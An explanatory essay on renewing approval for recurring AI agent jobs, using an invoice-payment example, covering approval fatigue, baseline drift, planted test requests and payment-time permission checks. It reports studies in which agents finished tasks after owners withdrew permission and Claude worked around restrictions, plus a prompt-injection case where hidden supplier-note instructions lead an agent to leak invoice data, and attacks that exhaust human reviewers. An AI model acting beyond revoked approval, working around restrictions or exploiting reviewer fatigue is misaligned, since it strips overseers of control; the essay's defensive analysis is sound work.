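Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommend review by a colleague on the team, backed by automated tests. This is close to what the invoice company would do anyway. The finance manager owns the job and the clerk sees its mistakes every week, so neither is an outsider in DORA's sense. The surveys are a reason not to send prompt edits to a committee unfamiliar with unmatched invoices, but they don't show that the owner can skip the review.

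AI has raised the number of changes that need checking. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people found that greater use of AI went with faster delivery but less stable software. This is a correlation between self-reported answers, and it doesn't separate changes that a person reviewed from those that nobody did. Still, a board that takes ten minutes to review each change can get through only twelve in a two-hour meeting, however many the agents have written. Automated tests can keep up, which leaves people more time to review the changes that fail the tests.

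### Changes that nobody records or wants to call important

A change trigger works only if somebody notices the change. A fingerprint check can detect a new tool definition, but nothing detected that the phone calls to suppliers had stopped.

The NRC has a partial answer. If a safety report describes what a pump has to do, an operator who changes the pump's bearings must consider whether the pump will still do it, even if the report never mentions bearings. The approved baseline can also describe what has to be done. "The accounts assistant phones suppliers" ties the check to a person who may leave. If the baseline instead says "Someone confirms new bank details before the supplier list changes", anyone who reorganises the accounts department can check whether that will still happen, provided they know the baseline exists.

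Temporary measures also escape notice. The NRC doesn't require an evaluation when an operator takes a component out of service for maintenance, but it regards a prolonged removal as having the same effect as a permanent change. Suppose someone at the invoice company switches off the duplicate-invoice check for a day while IT repairs a database, then forgets to switch it back on. By the third month, the company has changed the job without deciding to. Logging each temporary measure with an end date would prevent this.

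Sometimes the change is in a different system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and others use that score to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it under a plan approved in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's maker tested it with the old scores, so it may now perform worse although it has not changed. No single system has had a substantial modification. Similarly, improving a supplier-records job could make the invoice job that reads its output perform worse. A job's baseline therefore needs to name the jobs that supply its data, and the owners of those jobs need to know who depends on them.

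Even when a change is on record, its owner has a reason to call it minor, because the label saves two hours of review and may let the payments go out on Friday. But the owner often knows the change best, so taking the decision away from them entirely would lose information. Audits are a reasonable compromise. Suppose the company logs 60 minor changes in a year, 6 of which should have gone to the manager. If an auditor rereads 10 at random, there is a 68% chance of finding at least one of the 6. That is worth an afternoon's work, provided the log includes the reasons for each classification. An auditor who finds one should then read the other 50.

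### Small changes that add up

The hardest problem is that minor changes can add up to a very different job, even if everyone is honest and every change is logged.

The nuclear rule shows how this happens. The NRC wanted operators to judge a change against the plant as it is now, including earlier changes, and not as it was when the plant got its licence. When it asked how large an increase in the radiation dose from an accident could be and still count as minimal, most commenters favored 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory guideline. Suppose an operator used that whole allowance seven times and measured the gap afresh each time. The share of the original gap left would be

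0.9^7 ≈ 48%

Seven steps, each minimal, would use up more than half of the safety margin. The dose would stay below the guideline, and the regulatory limits would still apply, as the invoice job's effect ceiling does. But when the manager approved the job, its distance from that ceiling was part of what made it acceptable.

The invoice job has the same problem if the company compares each version only with the one before. In the earlier example, the accepted difference between invoice and order starts at 1% in January and rises by half a percentage point a month. If the company's rule sends only increases of more than one point to the manager, none of these monthly changes would reach the manager, even after the total increase passes one point.

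| Month | Accepted difference | Increase since last month | Increase since January |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| February | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| March | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| April | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points, so the manager reviews it |
| December, without a review | 6.5% | 0.5 points | 5.5 points |

Measured against the previous month, the rule never takes effect. Measured against the approved baseline, it does so in April.

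A replay test needs the same reference point. Suppose six prompt edits each change the outcome for a different 8 of the 500 saved invoices. Comparing each version with the previous one shows only 8 differences each time, while comparing the sixth version with the stored January results shows all 48.

This works only if the baseline stays fixed until a person approves the whole job again. The FDA has a similar rule for companies that seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The changed version can serve as a reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Similarly, when the manager accepts one edit to the invoice job, that edit can go live, but the January baseline stays. If each accepted edit moved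 the baseline, the company would again be comparing each version only with the one before it.

The NRC's reason for using the current plant still holds, because a change acts on the job as it is now. A new rule for missing order numbers that would be harmless with January's supplier list may be dangerous with September's. So the company has to test the current job with the proposed change, then compare the results with January's.

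Each change also has to be assessed separately. The NRC worried that an operator might evaluate several changes together and let an improvement in one hide a deterioration in another. For example, a stricter check on duplicates could prevent ten wrong payments a year while a looser check on new suppliers causes ten. The total number of wrong payments would stay the same, but the manager would probably want only the stricter check.

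This comparison takes longer as the differences accumulate. After a year it might cover two model changes, thirty logged edits and a new bank connection. A manager who reads it before each decision will start to skim. The company can set a limit in January, such as fifteen logged changes, after which the job needs a fresh approval even if all of them were minor.

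## Whether people asked again really review

A date, a run of bad results or a change can trigger a new approval request, and in each case someone asks the finance manager whether the invoice job may continue. The log will show the same "approved" whether the manager takes two hours to answer or two seconds.

The manager's answer counts as a fresh approval only if the manager knows what the job does now, what has changed since January, and what nobody has checked. The manager also needs time to read this information, so a request that arrives an hour before the payment run is too late. Each part of the request needs someone competent to judge it. A finance manager can judge whether to pay invoices that lack an order number, but probably can't judge a new tool definition, so someone in IT has to answer that part. Finally, the manager must be able to refuse, which isn't possible in practice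 if refusing would leave 120 suppliers unpaid because nobody is free to pay them by hand.

Clicking "approve" doesn't prove that the manager really reviewed the job. The company has a little more reason to believe it if the manager opened the evidence first, and much more if the manager can explain afterwards what had changed and what would have led to a refusal.

### What acceptance rates show

Users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. A renewal request resembles a plan more than a prompt about a single command, so the 39% rejection rate is encouraging. It doesn't measure how well people spot danger, though, because many of those users may only have wanted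 a different plan.

OpenAI says it has a second agent review requests in Codex because frequent prompts lead users to switch to full access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't fully understand (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). For example, a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that lets the agent run almost anything.

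The second agent approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of OpenAI's real traffic, but refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent had gone too far. So a high approval rate can mean either that the requests were good or that nobody was paying attention.

Suppose one request in 100 is bad, and two reviewers both accept every good one. The first catches 90% of the bad requests, and so accepts 99.1% of all requests. The second catches 14% and accepts 99.9%. Their acceptance rates are almost the same, but the second lets through more than eight times as many bad requests.

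To tell real review from automatic approval, the company needs some requests whose correct answer it already knows. It can plant a request that should be refused, or have a second person recheck a random sample of accepted requests without seeing the first reviewer's decision. It can also count the accepted requests that later caused harm, but that takes longer and misses any harm nobody notices.

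### More automatic approval, more interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise agents, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and its public API. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the text of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). These figures cover interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

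Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The study can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. The strategy also depends on someone watching, and nobody watches the invoice job run, so a company that approves a recurring job with the same relaxed attitude gets the automatic approvals without the interruptions.

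### Tests with bad requests

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains that drop, but not why they missed about 83% of the commands while they were still fresh, so fewer prompts alone would not have solved the problem.

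Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than a finance manager with real money at stake. Independent studies use different tasks, so their percentages aren't comparable, but they also find that people approve many things they should question.

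In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked about every action allowed 40% of these seven. Another group was asked about only ten actions picked by a model, including all seven, and allowed 46% of the seven. So a shorter list in which most requests deserved a refusal didn't make people more careful.

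People in a third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because this group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". Some approvals were also probably deliberate. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

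In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because few people like to admit carelessness. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. Software that turns ten quick clicks into a standing approval may therefore be relying on clicks made out of fatigue.

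*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

### Familiar warnings and convincing answers

Psychologists call it habituation when a response weakens as the same signal repeats. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), in which 102 people installed phone apps over three weeks and saw about five permission warnings each weekday. At first they rejected 87% of the apps that asked for risky permissions. By the end, people whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, and people whose warning kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

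No participant was harmed by ignoring a warning, so some may have reasonably concluded that the warnings meant little. Attention also partly recovered after a day without warnings. It should therefore decline less with a monthly renewal request than with a prompt every few minutes, but people can still miss a new fact in a familiar form. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed.

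Reviewers who read every word can still over-rely on an agent, trusting an answer because it looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A tidy weekly summary from the invoice job could reassure the manager in the same way.

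**Does rising approval show habituation or earned trust?** *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten proposed changes. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months in 2025, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about all code.

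Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because trust alone shouldn't make people inspect less. But if the AI-written code improved during those months, reviewers could have approved more and commented less because they found fewer faults. The study didn't measure code quality directly. Counting later defects in the approved code would help settle the question.

### Managers who approve everyone's access

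Security staff have complained for years that managers "rubber-stamp" access reviews by selecting the whole list and clicking "approve".

Independent figures are scarce. Academic researchers cite a case study in which reviewers withdrew 1.2% of the permissions they reviewed, although an estimated fifth or so were excessive. Even if every withdrawal was correct, the reviewers removed only about 6% of what they should have. This is a single case, and the 6% depends on the estimate of a fifth, but it compares the reviewers with something other than their own answers.

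Industry articles give rounder numbers. Gupta (2026) writes that reviewers approve over 95% of access and spend under ten seconds on each decision. CyberSecTools says that managers approve 70 to 90% of requests "without meaningful review". Both attribute their figures to unnamed "studies", so readers can't check what the figures measure or whether they conflict.

*Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the share of permissions that each review removes and considering reviewing less often if the share is low. That makes sense only if the reviewers are attentive. In the case study, the 1.2% removal rate would have been an argument for reviewing less often, even though most of the excessive permissions stayed in place. Before following this advice, the invoice company should check whether its reviewers can find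 a problem it already knows about.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Showing the manager only what differs from the approved baseline** shortens the request. The blog post *Access certification & attestation* (2010) already recommended reviewing only changes each quarter and everything once a year, but it gives no evidence that this works. The yearly review matters because a list of differences leaves out whatever nobody recorded, such as the phone calls to suppliers that stopped in May.

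How the request presents the evidence also seems to matter. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use an example close to the invoice job. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asking permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so an ordinary approval prompt looks harmless.

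Eighty volunteers each received one of four versions of the request and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restriction.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
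| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further improvement from the log to the combined statement could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either the log or the combined statement. The better requests took about twice as long to answer as the short description, which would be a serious burden at a hundred prompts a day but trivial for a monthly renewal.

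In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. So if a company asks its managers whether they like the new renewal form, they could say yes even if it hasn't made their reviews more accurate.

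Companies tend to favour **asking less often** as the remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, in submissions to the US government, both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft proposed sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested software that asks again only when an agent goes beyond the scope of an earlier permission. Only 3 of the 16 participants said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Participants chose lasting permissions with limits, such as searching one folder, in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary, unlimited "Always Allow". Earlier answers covered 41.9% of the agent's actions without another prompt. This is a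 good result for a small study, but it doesn't show that people refused more bad requests when the software did ask.

Timing is easier to get right. The company can send the invoice job's approval request several days before the payment run and avoid the last week of the quarter, when the finance manager is closing the accounts.

**Planting bad requests** lets the company measure attention directly. Someone could add a false change to the invoice job's renewal request, such as permission to pay suppliers who aren't on the list. Accepting it must have no real effect, and the manager should learn right afterwards that it was planted. A reviewer who catches half of all bad requests would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so even five planted items can reveal a serious problem. Anthropic's experiment used this method to measure attention but didn't test whether planted items also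 improve it. If planted items are too frequent or too obvious, people may learn to look only for them.

**A reviewer who doesn't own the job** has less reason to approve it without checking. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either idea. An outsider also knows less about the work, and the surveys of software teams found no sign that approval from outside the team reduced failures. The company could have the clerk check the evidence and write a recommendation before the manager gives an opinion, then let the manager decide. This works only if the clerk can disagree with the manager without suffering for it.

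**An automatic first review** can remove obvious dangers before a person looks. In Anthropic's test, auto mode alone stopped 937 of 1,053 commands, and people caught only six of those it missed. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and Anthropic says auto mode is no "drop-in replacement" for careful human review where the stakes are high.

Automatic reviewers can also miss actions that go beyond what the manager approved. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions in which agents had exceeded an earlier permission 291 times. Auto mode stopped 6 of these actions, and the researchers' own software flagged 278. Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, but most of the 291 were ordinary actions in the wrong place, such as deleting a folder in another project. Similarly, a $490 payment looks harmless unless the reviewer has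 the manager's rule that every payment must have a matching order. An automatic review of the invoice job therefore needs the approved baseline as well as a general list of dangers.

### A bad and a good renewal request

Here is a bad request for the invoice job (both examples are illustrative):

> **Your invoice agent needs renewal.** 38 successful runs, no issues reported. Payments stop at 5 p.m. today unless you renew.
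>
> **Renew now** | Remind me later

The manager learns nothing about what has changed. Run labels and the agent's own reports are weak evidence that the payments were correct. The deadline pressures the manager to approve, and there is no button to reject.

A better request might look like this:

> **Should the invoice job keep paying suppliers? Please decide by October 14. The next payment run is on October 16.**
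>
> **What you approved in January:** "Pay invoices under $5,000 that match a purchase order, to suppliers on our list."
>
> **What has changed since then**
> - The job can now create a missing order for any invoice under $500, and purchasing can add suppliers without asking accounts. Together, these let someone in purchasing add a supplier and have a $490 invoice paid that nobody ordered. *(Open both edits)*
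> - The current model shuts down on November 30. In a test on 500 saved invoices, the proposed replacement paid two forgeries that the current model left for the clerk. It is not in use yet. *(Open the two invoices)*
>
> **What the clerk found:** one wrong payment among 760 randomly chosen invoices.
>
> **What nobody has checked since January:** whether someone still phones suppliers who report new bank details. Mark in accounts can tell you.
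>
> **Your decision:** continue as now | continue without the $500 rule | lower the limit to $1,000 | stop, and the clerk pays by hand
>
> **Your reason, in a sentence:**

This request follows the four principles that Hossain and colleagues used for their best version. It quotes the original restriction, describes the exact changes, states their combined effect in one sentence, and links each claim to evidence and shows the gaps. They tested these principles on single actions, so applying them to renewing a whole job is an extrapolation.

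The new model has no button because it needs a separate decision after someone has fixed the problem with forgeries. If the request combined the two questions, a manager who wanted to keep the job running might approve the model by accident. The request also starts with whatever is new, so it will look different each time, which should slow habituation a little.

The question about phone calls is the most important one on the form because the job's data doesn't contain the answer. A manager who asked Mark would learn that the calls stopped in May, but if they click "continue as now" without asking him, the stale approval stays in force, however good the form is.

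### Can more triggers make a job less safe?

More requests give a reviewer more chances to catch a problem, but they also use up the attention needed to catch it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every bad request until the number of requests reaches a set limit. Beyond that, each request makes the reviewer two percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%.

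When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64% of 125 test actions for review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending all 125 let through 57%. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action behind a stream of harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. In the invoice job, a fraudster could tire the clerk with dozens of oddly formatted invoices before sending the forgery.

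As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. No human reviewers took part. The reply to the argument is that the number of requests matters less than which ones the company selects. To illustrate with Turan's formula, suppose the company's AI jobs go through 100 changes a month, 5 of them dangerous, and one reviewer has a capacity of 25.

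| Changes sent to the reviewer | Dangerous ones among them | Average reliability | Dangerous ones caught |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| All 100 | 5 | 56% | 2.8 |
| 30 picked by a good filter | 4 | 99% | 4.0 |
| 30 picked at random | 1.5 on average | 99% | 1.5 |

Cutting the requests from 100 to 30 helps if the filter is good but does harm if it picks at random. In this example, the filter has to include at least 56% of the dangerous changes to do better than asking about everything. A company can estimate what share its filter includes by running it on past changes that it knows were dangerous.

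In the formula, a reviewer who gets few requests catches almost everything, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Yan's participants approved as many excessive actions from a short, well-chosen list as from a long one. So a good filter is worth having, but the company also needs to improve the requests and test its reviewers. Otherwise it has to make up for poor reviews with much more frequent ones, as in the expiry calculation.

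When several triggers fall in the same month, for example the review date, a new model and an alarm about the clerk's workload, one request can cover them all, with a separate decision for each where necessary. An urgent problem, such as a payment to a forger, shouldn't wait for the others.

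## What the job does once its approval has lapsed

The finance manager may refuse to renew approval for the invoice job or never answer the request. Either way the approval lapses, but that alone doesn't stop payments. The bank credential still works, and the schedule will start another run on Friday. The company therefore has to decide in advance what the job should do when its approval lapses.

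### Five ways to respond

The company can **stop the job at once**, even in the middle of a run. This is right when the next action could do serious harm, for example after the job has paid a forger. But it leaves work unfinished. If the job has sent 60 of 120 payments, someone has to know which 60, or the next run may send them again. Payments already waiting at the bank will also go out unless somebody cancels them there.

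**Skipping the next run** is tidier because the current one finishes first. It suits work that can wait, such as a weekly summary of bug reports.

The job can also **prepare drafts**. It keeps reading and matching invoices, but a clerk releases each payment. This works only if the clerk has time and really reads the drafts.

With tighter limits, the job might pay bills under $1,000 and leave the rest for the clerk. That helps when the worst harm comes from large payments, but it does little against someone who sends many false invoices for $490.

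Finally, the job can **continue unchanged for a fixed grace period**. This makes sense when a missed run would do real damage and the only problem is that nobody has answered the approval request.

Three of these responses are easy to compare by cost. Let p be the chance that something is wrong with the job, and H the harm, in dollars, that one ordinary run would do if so. Continuing for a week costs pH on average. Skipping a week costs $2,000 in late fees and manual work, as in the earlier example. Having the job produce drafts takes six hours of the clerk's time, or $240. If the clerk catches four in five wrong payments, the average total is $240 + 0.2pH. These figures are illustrative.

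| Why the approval lapsed | p | H | Continue | Drafts | Skip |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Nobody answered the 28-day review | 4% | $2,000 | $80 | $256 | $2,000 |
| Someone switched the model without asking | 30% | $2,000 | $600 | $360 | $2,000 |
| The job paid a forger | 50% | $30,000 | $15,000 | $3,240 | $2,000 |

Each cause has a different cheapest response, so one rule for every lapse would be a mistake. (The 4% comes from the earlier assumption that the approval goes stale about once every two years.)

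In the first row, continuing is cheaper than drafts until p reaches 15%, roughly three months after the missed date. But with a grace period that long, the manager would learn that the date doesn't matter. Allowing one or two more runs before switching to drafts seems more sensible.

Parts of a job may also need different responses to a lapse. Suppose a nightly job copies the company's files and deletes copies more than 90 days old. After a lapse, the job should normally keep copying and stop deleting, because a missed copy could mean losing a day's work if a disk fails, while an unnecessary copy does almost no harm. But copying is the dangerous part if the approval lapsed because criminals broke into the storage provider.

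### Agents that carry on without permission

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when an agent acts on an approval that doesn't cover the action or no longer holds. It begins with 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the product did, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, a Claude Code user could approve a specific version of a plugin and get different code with the same name.

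In the other five, the approval stayed in effect despite a later change. An agent called OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. It could also carry out an action that was already queued when its owner tightened the rules. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on 18 invented tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record or service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent got either no signal, a notice with the result of its preparation, or a status tool it could check at any time. The table gives the runs in which the agent finished the task without permission.

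| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

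The first column is a little unfair to the models, because in most of those runs the agent had no way to discover the change. But in 14 of the 36, the agent could have found it with its ordinary tools for reading records. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without permission in 8 of those 14, and Sonnet did in 9.

A timely notice almost solved the problem for the three stronger models. It helped Gemma and Qwen less, partly because Qwen often sent the change together with its preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. So if the company marks the invoice job as "lapsed" on a status page, some models will not check the page.

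Sometimes even an obedient model can't stop, because it gets no further turn before the action runs. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then carry out the action without checking whether the facts have changed. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during that pause, LangChain made all 28 pending changes without valid permission.

The job's record may not show such actions either. In three of the customer service tasks from tau-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in every run, and they received full marks because the official scoring checks only the final database. Similarly, the bank statement would show a correct payment even if the approval had lapsed an hour earlier.

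A company also cannot count on a model to stop when it meets an obstacle. In most of the unintended actions covered by Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude worked around a restriction.

Software outside the model has to enforce the lapse. A line in the prompt such as "make no payments after July 31" still helps, because it reduces the effort the model wastes on payments that the software will refuse. But a payment after that date has to fail even if the model ignores the line, never receives it or finds a way around it.

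### A check at the moment of payment

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check permission at the last point where the system can still withhold the action. For a $1,180 payment by the invoice job, the software would ask five questions:

1. Is there an approval in force that covers this payment?
2. Are the facts it depends on still true, such as the supplier's confirmed bank details?
3. Have the necessary earlier steps finished, such as a clerk's check?
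4. Do the payee, account and amount match what the approval covers?
5. Is this run still allowed to act, or has someone cancelled it?

All five answers have to come from the same approval. Suppose the manager approves the job in January with one version of the supplier list. The list changes in May, and the manager approves the job with the new version but withdraws that approval a week later. A careless check would let the payment through because January's approval is still live and May's covered the current list, even though no live approval covers payments from the new list.

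The check and the payment also have to be a single step that nothing can interrupt. If the software checks at 10:00:00 and pays at 10:00:01, the manager can withdraw the approval in between. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, software that checked again shortly before acting still let through changes whose approval the owner had withdrawn after the check.

A single step is harder to arrange when one system holds the approvals and another makes the payments. The approval system can then issue a short-lived reservation for that exact payment, which the payment system uses up as it pays. If the manager withdraws the approval after that reservation is issued, the payment can still go out until the reservation expires. The tests used expiry times of up to ten seconds, which would be a tolerable delay for paying suppliers.

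The added check took less than a millisecond on average, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. With the check in place, no change went through without permission, but this result was nearly guaranteed because the check and the scoring applied the same rule.

In a set of programming tasks, the owner secretly withdrew permission to publish code to the live system. The instructions named a separately approved test system as a fallback. After the refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs, and in the twelfth the agent stopped. A lapse therefore doesn't have to waste the week's work. If the invoice job's instructions name a drafts folder and the job has permission to write there, it will probably use the folder when the bank payment fails.

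The software, like Shajari's prototype, checks only the facts somebody listed, so it could miss that the phone calls to suppliers have stopped. But listing too much can block harmless actions. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to a counter covering a whole service, the check refused all nine harmless cases in one test. Tying approval to the entire supplier list would similarly block every payment whenever someone corrected a phone number. It is better to tie each payment's approval to that supplier's bank details.

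The check also covers only the actions that pass through it. A company can't rewrite its bank's software, but it can put its own small payment service in front of the bank. Only that service would have a working bank credential, so the agent would have to request every payment through it.

### Runs that wait and tasks that switch off

Claude Code has no single response to a lapsed approval, but it handles several kinds of interruption. For example, a cloud run that reaches a permission prompt waits until someone opens it and answers. The run takes no action in the meantime, which is a safe default for payments but a poor one for backups.

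Waiting becomes risky when the answer comes late. If the invoice job stops at a prompt on Friday and the manager clicks "allow" nineteen days later, the agent will act on a nineteen-day-old supplier list unless it reads the records again. The job's owner should have such a run start over. A stalled desktop run might also cause later runs to be skipped, since Anthropic lists a previous run still in progress as one reason for skipping a run.

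The consequences are stricter when a cloud task loses its connection to GitHub, where it gets its code. If the connection is missing or has expired when a run is due, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours. If the user reconnects within that time, the task resumes automatically. After that, Anthropic turns the task off, and the user has to reconnect and turn it back on.

An hourly task could miss about three days of runs before it switches off. A weekly task would miss one run and be off well before the next. The final switch-off is useful because it keeps a task that has been inactive for a month from starting again when somebody restores the connection for another reason. But reconnecting, like typing a password, is not a fresh approval.

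If a user's subscription is paused, Anthropic puts their tasks on hold until the user turns them back on. If the user reaches a usage limit and hasn't bought extra credit, Anthropic rejects further runs until the limit resets, and runs then resume automatically. Resuming automatically seems fine after a short interruption that raises no doubt about permission, but a person should restart the job after its approval has lapsed.

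When a lapsed job restarts, someone has to decide what to do about the work it missed. After a computer has been asleep, Claude Code's desktop app checks the past seven days and, for each task that missed runs, starts one catch-up run for the latest. That is enough for backups, since one new backup makes up for several missed ones. But if the invoice job has been off for three weeks, about 360 invoices are waiting, and a prompt to "pay this week's invoices" would leave out most of them. A prompt to pay everything could send almost $1.8 million in one run without any invoice breaking the $5,000 limit. When giving fresh approval, the manager should also decide how to clear the backlog, perhaps by having the clerk release the first batch.

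### Web certificates and renewal by machine

Websites rely on expiry dates on a far larger scale. A certificate issuer checks that whoever runs a site controls its address, then issues a security certificate that browsers accept until its expiry date. After that, browsers show visitors a warning instead of the page, even if nothing else is wrong with the site.

Working websites go offline when their owners forget to renew certificates. Akamai blames manual tracking in spreadsheets and calendars, along with certificates that nobody recorded, though as a technology vendor it has an interest in promoting automation. A company that lists its AI jobs in a spreadsheet could likewise miss a payment run because someone forgot to renew the job's approval.

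The industry has nevertheless chosen much shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47. According to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the limit fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers voted in favor, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against.

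The arguments in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) apply closely to AI jobs. A certificate is accurate on the day it is issued, but the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the facts have changed. Issuers can withdraw a certificate early, but this works only if the issuer acts and the news reaches the browser. The forum admits that withdrawals don't consistently happen on time, even when the rules require them. An expiry date doesn't depend on either step, because the browser can read the date in the certificate and reject the certificate once that date has passed. The invoice company can use the same method by giving the job's credential a short life.

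A 47-day certificate needs renewing about eight times a year, too often for most organisations to do by hand. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate*, a university help page, recommends ACME, a standard that lets software request, renew and withdraw certificates automatically. According to the page, this should reduce human error and prevent accidental expiry.

Even when a machine handles every renewal, a website certificate's expiry date still forces a new check of the one fact it certifies, which is who controls the web address. By March 2029, an issuer will be able to rely on an earlier check for only ten days. If the site's owner has lost the address, the new check fails and the old certificate soon expires.

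When renewal is automatic, people lose a chance to notice that nobody wants what is being renewed any more. A forgotten website can renew its certificate for years, as long as its server keeps running and someone keeps paying for the domain name. Renewal also doesn't show that the site is honest, because the certificate never showed that.

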